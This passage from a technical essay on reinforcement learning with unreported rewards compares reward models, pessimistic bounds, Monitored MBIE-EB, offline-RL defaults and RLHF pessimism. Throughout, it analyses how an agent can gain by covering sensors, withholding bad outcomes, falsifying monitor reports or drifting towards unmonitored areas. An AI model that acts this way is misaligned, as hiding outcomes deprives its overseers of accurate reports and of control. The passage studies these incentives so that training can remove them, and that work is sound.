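Both areas fit the tabular pattern and contradict the text, and discounting doesn't resolve the contradiction. With γ = 0.99, asking at every step would reduce the return by 12.7, when the best possible return is at most 21. That would leave the zero-default agent with less than 40% of the best return, but its area is 71% of the reward-model agent's.

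The text probably swaps the two labels. The mistake could instead be in the tables, in which case neural networks would reverse the tabular result. Running the published code would show which is wrong. The reward-model agent performs best under either reading.

### Rewards that no one ever reports

In the second experiment, the robot has no control over monitoring. It sees its rewards in the left half of the room and never in the right half, and each half contains four plants. This half-room problem is unsolvable under the earlier definition, because nothing in the robot's experience rules out a world in which it should leave the plants on the right alone.

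The agent with the reward model watered the plants in both halves and collected nearly the same reward in each. Mohammedalamen and Bowling divided the reward model's mean squared error on unmonitored steps by its error on monitored ones and got 1.004 ± 0.013, so its estimates were about as accurate on the right as on the left. The agent with a default of zero neglected the plants on the right and often spilled water on the floor. The dropping agent watered some of the plants on the right but avoided those near the walls.

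This result doesn't refute the claim that the problem is unsolvable. The network treated plants on the right like plants on the left, which was correct because Mohammedalamen and Bowling had built the room that way. If they had made watering on the right harmful, the robot would have received exactly the same data and still watered those plants.

The third experiment changes the world only by adding four cacti to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus earns −1. The robot's inputs represent cacti as [0, 1, 1] and ordinary plants as [1, 1, 0], so it has the information to tell them apart. But it never observes the reward for watering a cactus, and it waters the cacti about as often as the plants.

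Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation and measure it with the same ratio of errors. A ratio near 1 means the estimates carry over well, and a ratio far above 1 means they don't. For the room with cacti, the ratio is about 2.05 × 10⁹.

The appendix gives this ratio an uncertainty of ± 6.83 × 10¹³, more than 30,000 times the ratio itself. The error on monitored steps is close to zero, so dividing by it produces an enormous number that keeps growing as training continues, even if the robot treats the cacti no worse. The error on cacti is easier to interpret. If the model predicts 1 for watering a cactus, it is off by 2 each time, and that error stayed high throughout training.

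The agent with a default of zero correctly left the cacti alone, but it also left the unmonitored plants alone. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's remedy, which they try in a simulated botanical garden, is a form of pessimism. They train many reward models and give more weight to the lowest predictions.

### What the estimate needs

The guarantee for the table holds only if the monitor sometimes reports each reward. An entry with no reports keeps its starting value, which then acts as a constant default for that action. This is especially likely for actions that disable the monitor. If draping a towel over the only sensor also blocks the report for that step, the monitor will never report the reward for draping the towel. With a starting value of 0, training gives the act itself a reward of 0, even if the owner would have given it −10. A second sensor that the towel doesn't cover would fix this.

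The monitor also has to be truthful, since R̂ copies the rewards it reports. If the monitor clips −10 to −1, training credits −1 for the action whether the monitor is on or off. A reward model also wouldn't help with the house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower. The table would record the maximum reading for standing in the shower, and training would keep crediting that reading after the sensor stopped working.

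False reports made through the monitor's own controls have a different effect. Suppose the robot has a monitor action that makes the sensor report 0 after a spill. The reward model uses one entry for the spill under both the honest and the false setting, so training credits the two settings equally. But after nine reports of −10 and one false 0, the entry's mean is −9, so every later spill is treated as less serious than it is.

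Filling in a missing reward also requires knowing the state and the action. In the grids, these are always known because only the reward goes missing. In a real kitchen, the same camera might supply both the reward and the only evidence that a jug fell over. If the robot covers the camera, the training procedure may have a record only of the robot moving its arm near the sink.

The best estimate is then an average over everything that might have happened. If one arm movement in ten causes a spill worth −10 and the rest earn 0, the estimate is −1. A robot that covers the camera after a spill gets −1 instead of −10 and gains 9. In general, if training credits reported rewards as they are, the monitor incentive when monitoring is free becomes

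rᵉ − E[rᵉ | what the training procedure still knows]

An agent that has information the training procedure lacks can gain from this difference by hiding worse-than-average outcomes. The designer could make the agent indifferent to monitoring again by crediting the same −1 at monitored steps, but a spill would then receive the same credit as any other arm movement, even with the camera on. It is better to record the robot's state and actions through a channel that keeps working when the reward monitor doesn't.

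### Overrated and unmonitored

Even a reward model that is right on average can draw an agent towards unmonitored places, because the agent goes where the estimated reward is highest, and a high estimate is more likely than a low one to be too high.

Suppose ten rooms have no sensors and each is truly worth 0.5 per visit. The reward model's estimates for these rooms have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.46, so the room with the highest estimate appears to be worth about 0.96. The robot will choose it over a monitored room worth 0.8 and earn 0.3 less on every visit.

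The overestimate grows with the number of options:

| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the robot overrates a monitored room, the reports from its visits correct the mistake. When an estimate rests on one misleading report, nine more reports reduce the expected error to a tenth of its original size. In an unmonitored room, the robot receives no reports however often it returns, so its estimate does not change.

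This difference leads the robot to favor unmonitored rooms even if every room is equally good. Suppose it chooses among ten monitored rooms, whose estimates have settled at the true value, and ten unmonitored rooms, whose estimates have the errors described above. The robot will prefer a monitored room only if all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of one in 1,024.

The robot is still monitor-indifferent in the sense used so far, because within any one room, training credits an action equally whether the monitor is on or off. The pull comes from comparing different rooms, so a designer who checks only the monitor incentive for each action will miss it.

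We assumed the errors were independent, but a neural network's errors are often related. The plant-watering robot probably overrated all four cacti for the same reason. If all ten unmonitored rooms share a single error, picking the one with the highest estimate adds no overestimate, and the robot ends up out of view half the time rather than almost always. When the shared error is positive, though, the robot overestimates the reward in every unmonitored room. If the plant-watering robot had to choose which half of the room to work in, it would overestimate the reward in the unmonitored half because it overrated the cacti.

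Occasional inspections would correct these errors slowly. If the owner checks one visit in twenty, it takes about 180 visits to get nine reports. If no inspection will ever reveal a reward, more visits don't help, and Kazemipour and colleagues replace the estimate with a worst-case assumption.

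## Pessimistic bounds

A pessimistic bound assigns an action a worst-case reward until a monitor first reports the actual one. After that, the bound no longer applies to that action, even when the monitor is off. A penalty for missing reward also substitutes a low value, but it applies at every unmonitored step, however familiar the action is.

Suppose the household robot's lowest possible reward is −10. A monitor has reported a reward of 1 for washing a plate, but none has ever reported on polishing the silver:

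| Action | Monitor | Credit with a penalty of −10 | Credit with a bound of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash a plate | on | 1 | 1 |
| Wash a plate | off | −10 | 1 |
| Polish the silver | off | −10 | −10 |

The bound in the second row removes most of the over-protection that a flat penalty causes. A robot that expected a return of 30 lost 1,030 under the penalty when its camera broke permanently. If the robot has already seen the rewards for its daily tasks, the bound still credits it with 30, so it has no reason to flood the kitchen to save the camera.

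The agent doesn't benefit from hiding a reward from the start either, because training gives an unreported action the lowest reward it could have. This also fixes a problem in the reward table, where the entry for draping a towel over the only sensor never changes from its starting value. If that value is −10 rather than 0, the robot has no reason to cover the sensor.

### The worst problem that fits the evidence

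Kazemipour and colleagues define the worst case using the set of indistinguishable problems, which differ only in the rewards that the monitor never reports. Each of those rewards could lie anywhere between the lowest possible reward, r_min, and the highest. In the worst of these problems, all of them equal r_min, and the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal policy for that problem.

This policy also has the best guaranteed return. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected (discounted) number of times the policy earns it. Because every problem in the set has the same transitions, these numbers are the same in each, and they are never negative. Lowering a hidden reward therefore never raises the return, so every policy does worst when all the hidden rewards are at r_min. If the monitor eventually reports every reward, the set contains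 only the true problem, and the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

In one example, an agent can go right, where there is a snake; up, where there are gold bars; or left, where there is either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent will never see what is on the left. The minimax-optimal choice is to go up, even if the treasure is there.

The paper's later experiments use rewards of −10 for a snake, 0.1 for gold and 1 for treasure. Going up therefore forgoes at most 0.9 and avoids a possible loss of 10.1. An agent that maximises expected reward would go left only if it were at least 92% sure of finding treasure, since 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 10 is about 0.1. The minimax-optimal agent goes up even at 99%, because it ignores how likely the worst case is.

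### Looking before assuming the worst

An agent that assumes the worst about everything it hasn't seen may never explore. Kazemipour and colleagues designed Monitored Model-Based Interval Estimation with Exploration Bonus (Monitored MBIE-EB) to avoid this. The algorithm tracks the average environment and monitor rewards and the frequency of each next state, and plans each episode from them.

The algorithm starts out optimistic. It adds a bonus of β/√N to each average, where N is the number of samples behind it, so an action with one sample gets ten times the bonus of an action with 100. The planned reward is

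R̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√Nᵉ + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√Nᵐ + β/√N

The first two terms are the average environment reward and its bonus, and the next two are the average monitor reward and its bonus. The last term is a bonus for uncertainty about where the action leads. Nᵉ counts only the times the monitor reported the environment reward. If the monitor never reports it, Nᵉ stays at 0 and the environment reward's bonus never shrinks, so the agent would keep going back to try to observe a reward it cannot see.

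For any environment action with no reports, the algorithm therefore replaces the first two terms with r_min. This stops the endless visits but can also keep the agent from trying actions whose rewards it could observe. If the agent could see the treasure on the left by going there, but had not yet gone, it would still value the treasure at −10 and so would never go and learn the actual reward.

The solution is to set aside some episodes for looking. In these "observe" episodes, the agent plans with a different reward, which consists of a bonus for rarely tried actions and, for any environment action still without a report, an optimistic estimate of the chance of getting one. After n tries without a report, that estimate is

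1 − e^(−b/n)

With b = 3, the upper bound on the chance of a report is the highest value at which n failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20. It is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after 100. The agent therefore tries hard at first to see each reward and gradually puts less effort into seeing those that never appear.

During an observe episode, the agent does not try to maximize either the environment reward or the monitor reward. A household robot in such an episode would flood the kitchen to learn what reward flooding gives, and would avoid it only afterwards. The algorithm limits this by making observe episodes rare. In practice, their number grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so with a base of 2 there would be about 10 in the first 1,000 episodes and 13 in the first 10,000.

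Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's policy is close to minimax-optimal on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance that the monitor reports a reward. If reports arrive 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times higher than if they always arrive. They also show that, in a simpler setting, essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

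The bound is far too loose to predict training time. One of its factors, 1/(1 − γ)⁵, is 10 billion when γ = 0.99. The bound is useful because it shows that the learning time is finite and which features of the problem lengthen it.

### The Bottleneck experiments

Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid called Bottleneck. Stopping at a treasure chest earns a reward of 1, stopping at gold bars earns 0.1, and reaching a snake earns −10. Some other cells also earn −10, but the monitor never reports that reward. Elsewhere, the monitor works as in the Button grid, with the same penalty of 0.2 per step.

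The minimax-optimal policy reaches the treasure by the shortest path that avoids the snake and the unreported cells, turning the monitor off if it was on at the start. A constant default of −10, by contrast, made agents in the small grids seek monitoring all the time. An agent with a pessimistic bound can switch its monitor off because the rewards it has already seen keep their values.

Monitored MBIE-EB learned this policy, but the comparison algorithm, Directed-E², introduced by Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, did not. Directed-E² kept visiting the unreported cells because its reward model starts with random values and no report ever corrects the values for those cells.

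In a harder version, the monitor reported only 5% of rewards while on, so each report took 20 monitored steps on average, at an average total penalty of 4. Monitored MBIE-EB still found the minimax-optimal policy, though much more slowly. When the researchers gave it a model of the monitor in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps on average, because it no longer had to learn which rewards it could observe.

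Monitored MBIE-EB also did better than the other algorithm on 43 of 48 earlier benchmarks and about equally well on the remaining five. But the monitor in these benchmarks eventually reports every reward, so the results show that Monitored MBIE-EB explores efficiently but provide little evidence about pessimism.

Even on Bottleneck, much of the advantage over Directed-E² comes from the reward model's initial value. Kazemipour and colleagues note that Directed-E² also converges to the minimax-optimal policy if its reward model starts at the lowest reward instead of at random. It still learned more slowly with that change, especially with monitors that have many states and actions.

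The hidden cells in Bottleneck are worth −10, so the worst-case assumption happens to be correct. If one of them had held the treasure, the minimax-optimal policy would have missed it, and the algorithm with random starting values might have found it by luck.

### Degrees of pessimism

In Monitored MBIE-EB, a single report changes an action's credit from the worst case to an optimistic estimate. Suppose the robot hurries while carrying plates, succeeds on its first monitored trip and earns 1. The credit for hurrying rises from −10 to 1 plus a bonus, although hurrying actually earns −0.1 on average. More reports would correct this, but if the camera breaks permanently after that trip, the credit stays optimistic.

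A graded bound moves away from the worst case more slowly as evidence builds up. One way to measure the remaining uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which is a set of reward models with different random starting points, and see how far their predictions differ. Suppose nine out of ten models predict a reward of 1 for some action and the tenth predicts −10. The credit then depends on how the designer combines them:

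| Rule | Credit |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten | −0.1 |
| Average of the lowest five | −1.2 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | −3.4 |
| Lowest prediction | −10 |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such rules from one formula:

credit = −τ log E[e^(−r/τ)]

Here E is the average over the predicted rewards, and τ sets the degree of pessimism. The credit approaches the plain average as τ grows and the lowest prediction as τ approaches 0. For the ten models above, the credit is −0.8 with τ = 10 and −7.7 with τ = 1. The first two terms of the formula's series expansion give another common rule, the average minus 1/(2τ) times the variance. The choice among these rules determines how much weight the most pessimistic models get.

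### The botanical garden

To address overgeneralisation, which had led their plant-watering robot to water cacti, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained an ensemble of 500 reward models on the monitored half of a simulated botanical garden. At each step of policy training, they drew N of the models at random and updated the policy using its average performance under the k models under which it performed worst. They tried k = 5 and k = 1, both with N = 10.

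Both halves of the garden contain ordinary plants and cacti, so this time the robot can learn that watering a cactus is bad. The unmonitored half also has plants of unfamiliar types, each represented by a combination of three inputs that never appears in the monitored half. The table gives the number of waterings per episode, with the paper's ratios converted to counts:

| Plant | Single reward model | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
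|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.26 | 4.23 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.79 |
| Unfamiliar, [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Unfamiliar, [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Unfamiliar, [0, 1, 0] | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar, [0, 0, 1] and [1, 0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pessimistic policies watered one unfamiliar type about a fifth as often and still tended the ordinary plants. Unlike a worst-case bound on every unreported reward, this method lets the robot work in the unmonitored half, because all the models have learned the value of ordinary plants.

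Nearly all of the reduction comes from the [1, 0, 0] plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest the single model treated them as a "super-plant" because their inputs are the exact opposite of a cactus's, [0, 1, 1]. The figure of 4.01 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

The increase in watering for ordinary plants can't come from caution. The researchers attribute it to the ensemble being more accurate than a single model, so the comparison combines the effects of accuracy and pessimism. A policy trained on all ten sampled models would show how much of the reduction in the other rows comes from pessimism. The counts also don't show whether the caution was useful, because a robot that avoids an unfamiliar plant lets it dry out if it needs water.

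### When zero is the lower bound

Researchers face a similar choice in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try anything new. Behaviour is often easier to record than to label with rewards, so most of the data may have no rewards.

In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) set every missing reward to zero, a method they call unlabeled data sharing (UDS). Zero is a pessimistic bound in their setting because it is the lowest reward the task can give, after rescaling if necessary. In a grid with penalties of −10, the same default hid the worst outcomes.

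Unlike a true bound, UDS assigns zero reward to every unlabelled sample, even if the same action has a label elsewhere in the data. If a fraction f of an action's samples have labels and its true reward is r, its average label is f × r. The best policy doesn't change if f is the same for every action, as with outages that are equally common everywhere, but if f varies, UDS undervalues the actions people labelled least.

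Yu and colleagues argue that filling in missing rewards with zero can still beat using a reward model, because the errors it introduces never overrate an action. In their tests on a simulated maze, with a few expert recordings labelled and many others unlabelled, UDS, which fills in zeros, scored 82.7, compared with 17.2 for using only the labelled data and 0 for predicting the missing rewards.

UDS did worse on a simulated hopping robot with mediocre labelled data and random unlabelled data. It scored 9.9, compared with 28.7 for ignoring the unlabelled data and 38.9 for using that data with its true rewards, so the zero rewards lowered the score. With expert labelled data and mediocre unlabelled data, UDS scored 64.4, again below the 77.1 for ignoring the unlabelled data. But using the true rewards scored only 64.6, so the drop came from the extra data rather than from the zero rewards.

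Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a graded version called PDS. It trains ten reward models and credits each action with

max(μ − wσ, 0)

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the standard deviation of the predictions and w is the degree of pessimism. With w = 0, this is ordinary reward prediction. With a very large w, every uncertain reward becomes 0, as in UDS.

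When each state-action pair has its own table entry, the paper's theoretical version of PDS subtracts a term proportional to 1/√(n + ν), where n is the number of labels for that entry and ν is a small constant. Monitored MBIE-EB instead adds a similar term, proportional to 1/√N, to encourage the agent to try uncertain actions. An offline agent can't try actions, so PDS only penalizes uncertain ones. More unlabelled recordings don't reduce the uncertainty about rewards, because they show only where actions lead.

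Hu and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated walking robots, using a scale on which 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Zero (UDS) | Prediction | PDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | expert | random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 |
| Hopper | random | expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 |
| Walker | expert | random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 |
| Walker | random | expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 |

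A default reward of zero works best when the unlabelled behaviour is poor and fails when it is good. PDS does not have the worst result in any row, although UDS beats it in the first row.

The two papers disagree sharply about one case. For the hopper with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, Yu and colleagues report a score of 95.9 for UDS, but Hu and colleagues report 4.3. The papers used different underlying algorithms, and Yu and colleagues had 100 unlabelled samples for every labelled one, while Hu and colleagues had two. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so when 99% of the recordings are from an expert, the agent probably copies the expert whatever the labels are. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) describes UDS as effective in "highly specific" scenarios, which fits this pattern.

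### Reward models for language models

A language model trained on human preferences has missing rewards even though a reward model scores every answer, because people have compared only a small sample of answers. For an answer unlike any in that sample, the score is an estimate of a reward nobody reported, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PET, a method that makes the reward model itself pessimistic. PET samples up to 128 answers to a prompt and picks the one with the highest score. It then lowers that score relative to an ordinary answer's, while keeping the reward model consistent with the human comparisons. After many rounds, an answer keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. PET resembles the minimax rule because it searches for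 a reward model that fits the evidence and is as unfavourable as possible to the answers that now look best.

They tested PET on summarising text with a model of about 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones. The usual safeguard against overrated answers is a penalty for drifting away from the model's original behaviour, so they trained with and without it:

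| Reward model | With drift penalty | Without drift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the drift penalty, pessimism prevented a collapse. But the best result was only 0.6 percentage points above the usual method, so the experiment shows that pessimism can replace the drift penalty but not that it produces much better summaries. Using both was worse than using either alone, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of too much pessimism.

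Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply a bound when choosing among finished answers, without further training the language model. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method subtracts each answer's error from its reward model score.

On school mathematics problems, picking the highest-scoring answer reached 79.3% accuracy at best but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. With the subtraction, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, unlike those used to train the small network, accuracy with 512 answers was 1.7% using the reward model alone and 11.0% with the subtraction. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so using the reward model's scores lowered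 accuracy on these tasks. However, the language model was not trained against the bound, and such training might produce answers that look typical but are still overrated.

### Setting the minimum and noticing novelty

A worst-case bound requires the designer to know the lowest possible reward. If the designer chooses −10 and the robot can start a fire with a reward of −100, an unreported fire counts as only −10. After one report, every later fire counts as −100, whether or not it is monitored. Under a flat penalty of −10, the robot would still gain 90 by hiding each fire.

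Setting the bound at −1,000 to be safe makes the robot avoid too much. Suppose the robot can reach jobs worth 20 by crossing a hallway that has no sensor, which takes one step and has a true reward of 0. With a bound of −10, the robot values the trip at about 10 and goes, but with −1,000 it stays away. The owner can fix this by watching the robot cross once, since a single report removes the bound. A penalty would require a working monitor in the hallway on every trip.

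If the robot ends up in a room where no monitor has reported on any action, every action gets −10, just as under a flat penalty, so the bound doesn't help the robot choose among them.

Graded bounds rely less on knowing the minimum, but they need an uncertainty estimate that rises in unfamiliar situations. A tabular method can count the reports for each situation, but a neural network has no such count for a situation it wasn't trained on. The models in an ensemble can agree even in an unfamiliar situation because they learn from the same data. If all ten models predict 1 for watering a cactus, every rule in the earlier table gives 1. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead identifies answers that are outliers in the reward model's internal representation, which works only if that representation separates unfamiliar answers from familiar ones.

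A designer who uses a pessimistic bound must also accept that the agent will miss some rewards it could have earned. In the half-room experiment, a robot that assumed the worst about every unreported reward would have stayed on the left and let the four plants on the right dry out. When four cacti were added on the right, the same assumption would have kept the robot from watering them.

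## Why the reward is missing

A reward model and a pessimistic bound can replace the same missing reward with very different numbers because they rest on different assumptions about why it is missing. The reward model fills in the action's typical reward, which makes sense if the report was lost by chance, whereas the pessimistic bound fills in the worst case, which makes sense if reports tend to go missing when something has gone wrong.

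Suppose the monitor reports an action's reward a share p of the time. On average, training then credits the action with

p × (mean of the reported rewards) + (1 − p) × d

If any rewards are missing, filling them in with a default value d gives the action's true average reward only when d equals the mean of the missing rewards. Whether it does depends on why the rewards are missing.

### Three kinds of gap

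*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) describes when a statistician can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data, and the household robot's log could contain all three.

Rewards are "missing completely at random" if each one has the same chance of going unreported. For example, the sensor might have a loose battery that cuts out now and then, whatever the robot is doing.

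Rewards are "missing at random" if the chance that a reward is missing varies only with things the log records. For example, the sensor in the damp cellar might fail more often than the one in the kitchen. The rewards are still missing at random if the log records which room the robot was in and, within each room, good and bad outcomes are equally likely to go unreported.

Rewards are "missing not at random" if the chance that a reward is missing depends on the reward itself, or on something else missing from the log. For example, when the robot drops a stack of plates, the crash may knock over the sensor, so the worst rewards are the least likely to arrive.

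*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook introduction to these categories, warns that most simple fixes work only for data missing completely at random. The defaults compared so far behave as follows:

| Default | Battery cuts out at random | Cellar sensor fails more often | Crash knocks the sensor over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant or penalty | keeps the order of actions but shrinks the differences | misjudges cellar jobs | accurate only if it equals the mean missing reward |
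| Dropping | right direction, smaller updates | pulls cellar jobs towards the baseline | overrates hurrying |
| Reward model | accurate | accurate if the room is an input | overrates hurrying |
| Pessimistic bound | accurate after enough reports | accurate after enough reports | overrates hurrying once reports arrive |

Here is a numerical example for the last column. As before, carrying plates quickly earns a reward of 1 on nine trips out of ten and −10 on the tenth, when the plates are dropped. Carrying them carefully always earns 0.5. Suppose the crash silences the sensor in eight drops out of ten. After 100 quick trips, the log has 90 rewards of 1, two of −10 and eight gaps where a reward of −10 is missing.

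The reported rewards average 0.76, so a reward model's estimate settles near that value and training favours hurrying. More data narrows the estimate around the same wrong value. Assigning a flat penalty of −10 to each missing reward gives the true average of −0.1, because all eight missing rewards were −10.

A designer can't tell from the log alone which kind of gap it contains. A robot that drops the plates about twice in 100 trips, with a sensor that fails at random, would produce the same record. The designer can still calculate how the value of hurrying depends on the missing rewards. If they average m, hurrying is worth 0.7 + 0.08m, which lies between −0.1 and 0.78. Hurrying beats being careful only if m is above −2.5. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends either this kind of what-if analysis or finding more data about the cause of the gaps. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable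 Missing Data* (2025) warns that the severity of a penalty can significantly change the estimated value.

More data about why a reward is missing can turn the third kind of gap into the second. For example, if the log records broken plates on the floor, the reason for the missing report is in the data, and a reward model that takes the broken plates as an input can be accurate again.

Even an imperfect record helps. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses what happens after an action to correct for rewards that went missing because of their value. Suppose a camera sees shards after 90% of drops and never after a safe trip. Training can estimate that rate from trips with reported rewards. If shards then appear after 90% of the unreported trips, all the unreported trips were drops. If shards appear after 45%, half the unreported trips were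 drops.

This inference works only if the shards are equally visible whether or not the reward report arrives. It would fail if the robot swept up the shards whenever it covered the sensor. Wei and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on simulated data and on hospital records of patients with sepsis.

### Trainers whose silence has a meaning

When a person watches the agent and doesn't respond, the silence may mean that they approve or disapprove of what it did. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) uses dog training as an example. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a withheld treat means the dog got something wrong. If a trainer only punishes mistakes, silence means the dog got it right.

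Their model of a trainer has three parameters. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. After judging an action correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. After judging it incorrect, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. The probability of silence is therefore

after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

after an incorrect action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

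The strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL) algorithm stores, for each situation, the probability that each action is the one the trainer wants. After each response from the trainer, including silence, it multiplies each action's probability by how likely that response would be if that action were the right one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

For example, an agent might choose among four directions, each with a starting probability of 25%. With ε = 0.05, a single silence has these effects:

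| Trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Probability that the chosen direction was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Responds to nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Mainly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 67% |

In the middle row, the algorithm in effect drops any sample for which the trainer gives no reward. This is correct if the trainer is equally likely to ignore good and bad actions.

SABL must be given the trainer's habits in advance, but a second version, I-SABL, infers them. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in some situations, the algorithm can check whether the trainer's silences in those situations followed right or wrong actions. It alternates between using its best guess at the right policy to estimate the trainer's habits and using the estimated habits to improve that guess.

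Loftin and colleagues tested both versions with volunteers, who trained a cartoon dog to chase rats approaching from the edges of a screen. The volunteers mainly rewarded the dog in 125 of the 227 training sessions, usually responded to both kinds of action in 93, mainly punished it in six and rarely responded in three. The researchers had recruited partly from dog-training groups, which probably raised the number of sessions in which volunteers mainly rewarded. Paid online workers responded to both kinds of action in 86% of 519 sessions and mainly rewarded in 11%.

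The first study compared SABL with two algorithms that average feedback as a number, +1 for a reward and −1 for a punishment. One drops steps without feedback, and the other counts them as zero. SABL learned a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the algorithm that drops silent steps and 19% for the one that counts them as zero. But SABL treated silence as uninformative in this study, so its advantage came from how it interpreted explicit feedback.

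The second study isolates the effect of silence. I-SABL, which interprets silence, learned a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version of SABL that ignores it. Only 26 people completed a session. Most had some experience training dogs, so their silence was unusually informative.

Simulated trainers in a 15×15 grid show what happens when the algorithm misreads silence. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the right policy among 192 candidates:

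| Algorithm's treatment of silence | Trainer mainly rewards | Trainer mainly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its meaning | 65 | 51 |
| Infers its meaning | 69 | 76 |
| Ignores it | 153 | 191 |
| Assumes the opposite meaning | failed in most runs | failed in most runs |

An agent that ignored silence still learned, but took two to four times as long as one that interpreted it correctly. An agent that interpreted silence incorrectly usually didn't learn at all, because it counted each silence after a mistake as approval, or each silence after a correct action as criticism.

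The meaning of a trainer's silence can also change during training. One of Loftin and colleagues' participants rewarded every correct response at first, but only some once the dog had improved. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that tapering off praise this way is useful because the trainer does not have to keep responding forever. However, if training counts silence as zero, the agent's estimate of an action's value falls when the trainer praises it less often, even though the trainer does so because the agent has learned it. An action that earns one reward of 1 and then nine silences averages only 0.1.

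The designer can instead tell trainers how the agent will interpret their silence. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which Cederborg and colleagues (2015) told trainers that the agent would take silence as positive or as negative. The agent performed well only if it interpreted silence the way trainers had been told it would.

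### When the agent controls the silence

If the agent decides which reports get through, a missing report is evidence about its outcomes. Economists have studied the same situation, for example with a seller who can show or withhold a quality certificate. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises, Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) found that a sender who can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything. This result is called unravelling.

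In training, the agent is the sender, the training procedure is the receiver, and the default d is the value the receiver gives to silence. The argument then has five premises:

1. The agent knows its outcome before it decides whether to let the report through.
2. It can withhold a report but can't falsify one.
3. Letting a report through is free.
4. There are no genuine outages, so every missing report is one the agent withheld.
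5. Training sets d to the mean of the withheld outcomes, and the agent takes whichever credit is higher.

Suppose the agent withholds a group of outcomes. Training credits each of them with the group's mean reward. The best outcome's reward is above that mean, so the agent gains by reporting that outcome. The mean of the rest is then lower, so the agent also gains by reporting the next-best outcome. This continues until only the worst possible outcome remains, and the agent gains nothing by withholding it.

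The process takes several rounds if training re-estimates the default after watching what the agent withholds. With outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a starting default of 0.5, the agent withholds everything below 0.5. Those outcomes average 0.25, which becomes the new default, and the agent then withholds only outcomes below 0.25. The default halves each round as it approaches the worst case. (The mean of the reported outcomes, which dropping can use as its default, drifts the other way.)

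A reporting cost stops this process early. If each report costs the agent 0.1, it withholds any outcome below d + 0.1. Those outcomes average (d + 0.1)/2, which becomes the next default:

| Round | Default, free reports | Share withheld | Default, reports cost 0.1 | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.3 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 12.5% | 0.2 | 30% |
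| 3 | 0.063 | 6.3% | 0.15 | 25% |
| Limit | 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 20% |

The default stops changing when d = (d + 0.1)/2, so d = 0.1 and the bottom 20% of outcomes stay hidden. The default is then accurate on average, but the agent still gets 0.1 for an outcome of 0.

Costs may also vary from day to day. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models a sender whose cost of disclosure is private and random, and may even be a benefit. Uncertainty about that cost can lead senders to systematically disclose bad news. For example, the robot might report an accident because covering the sensor that day would take a long detour.

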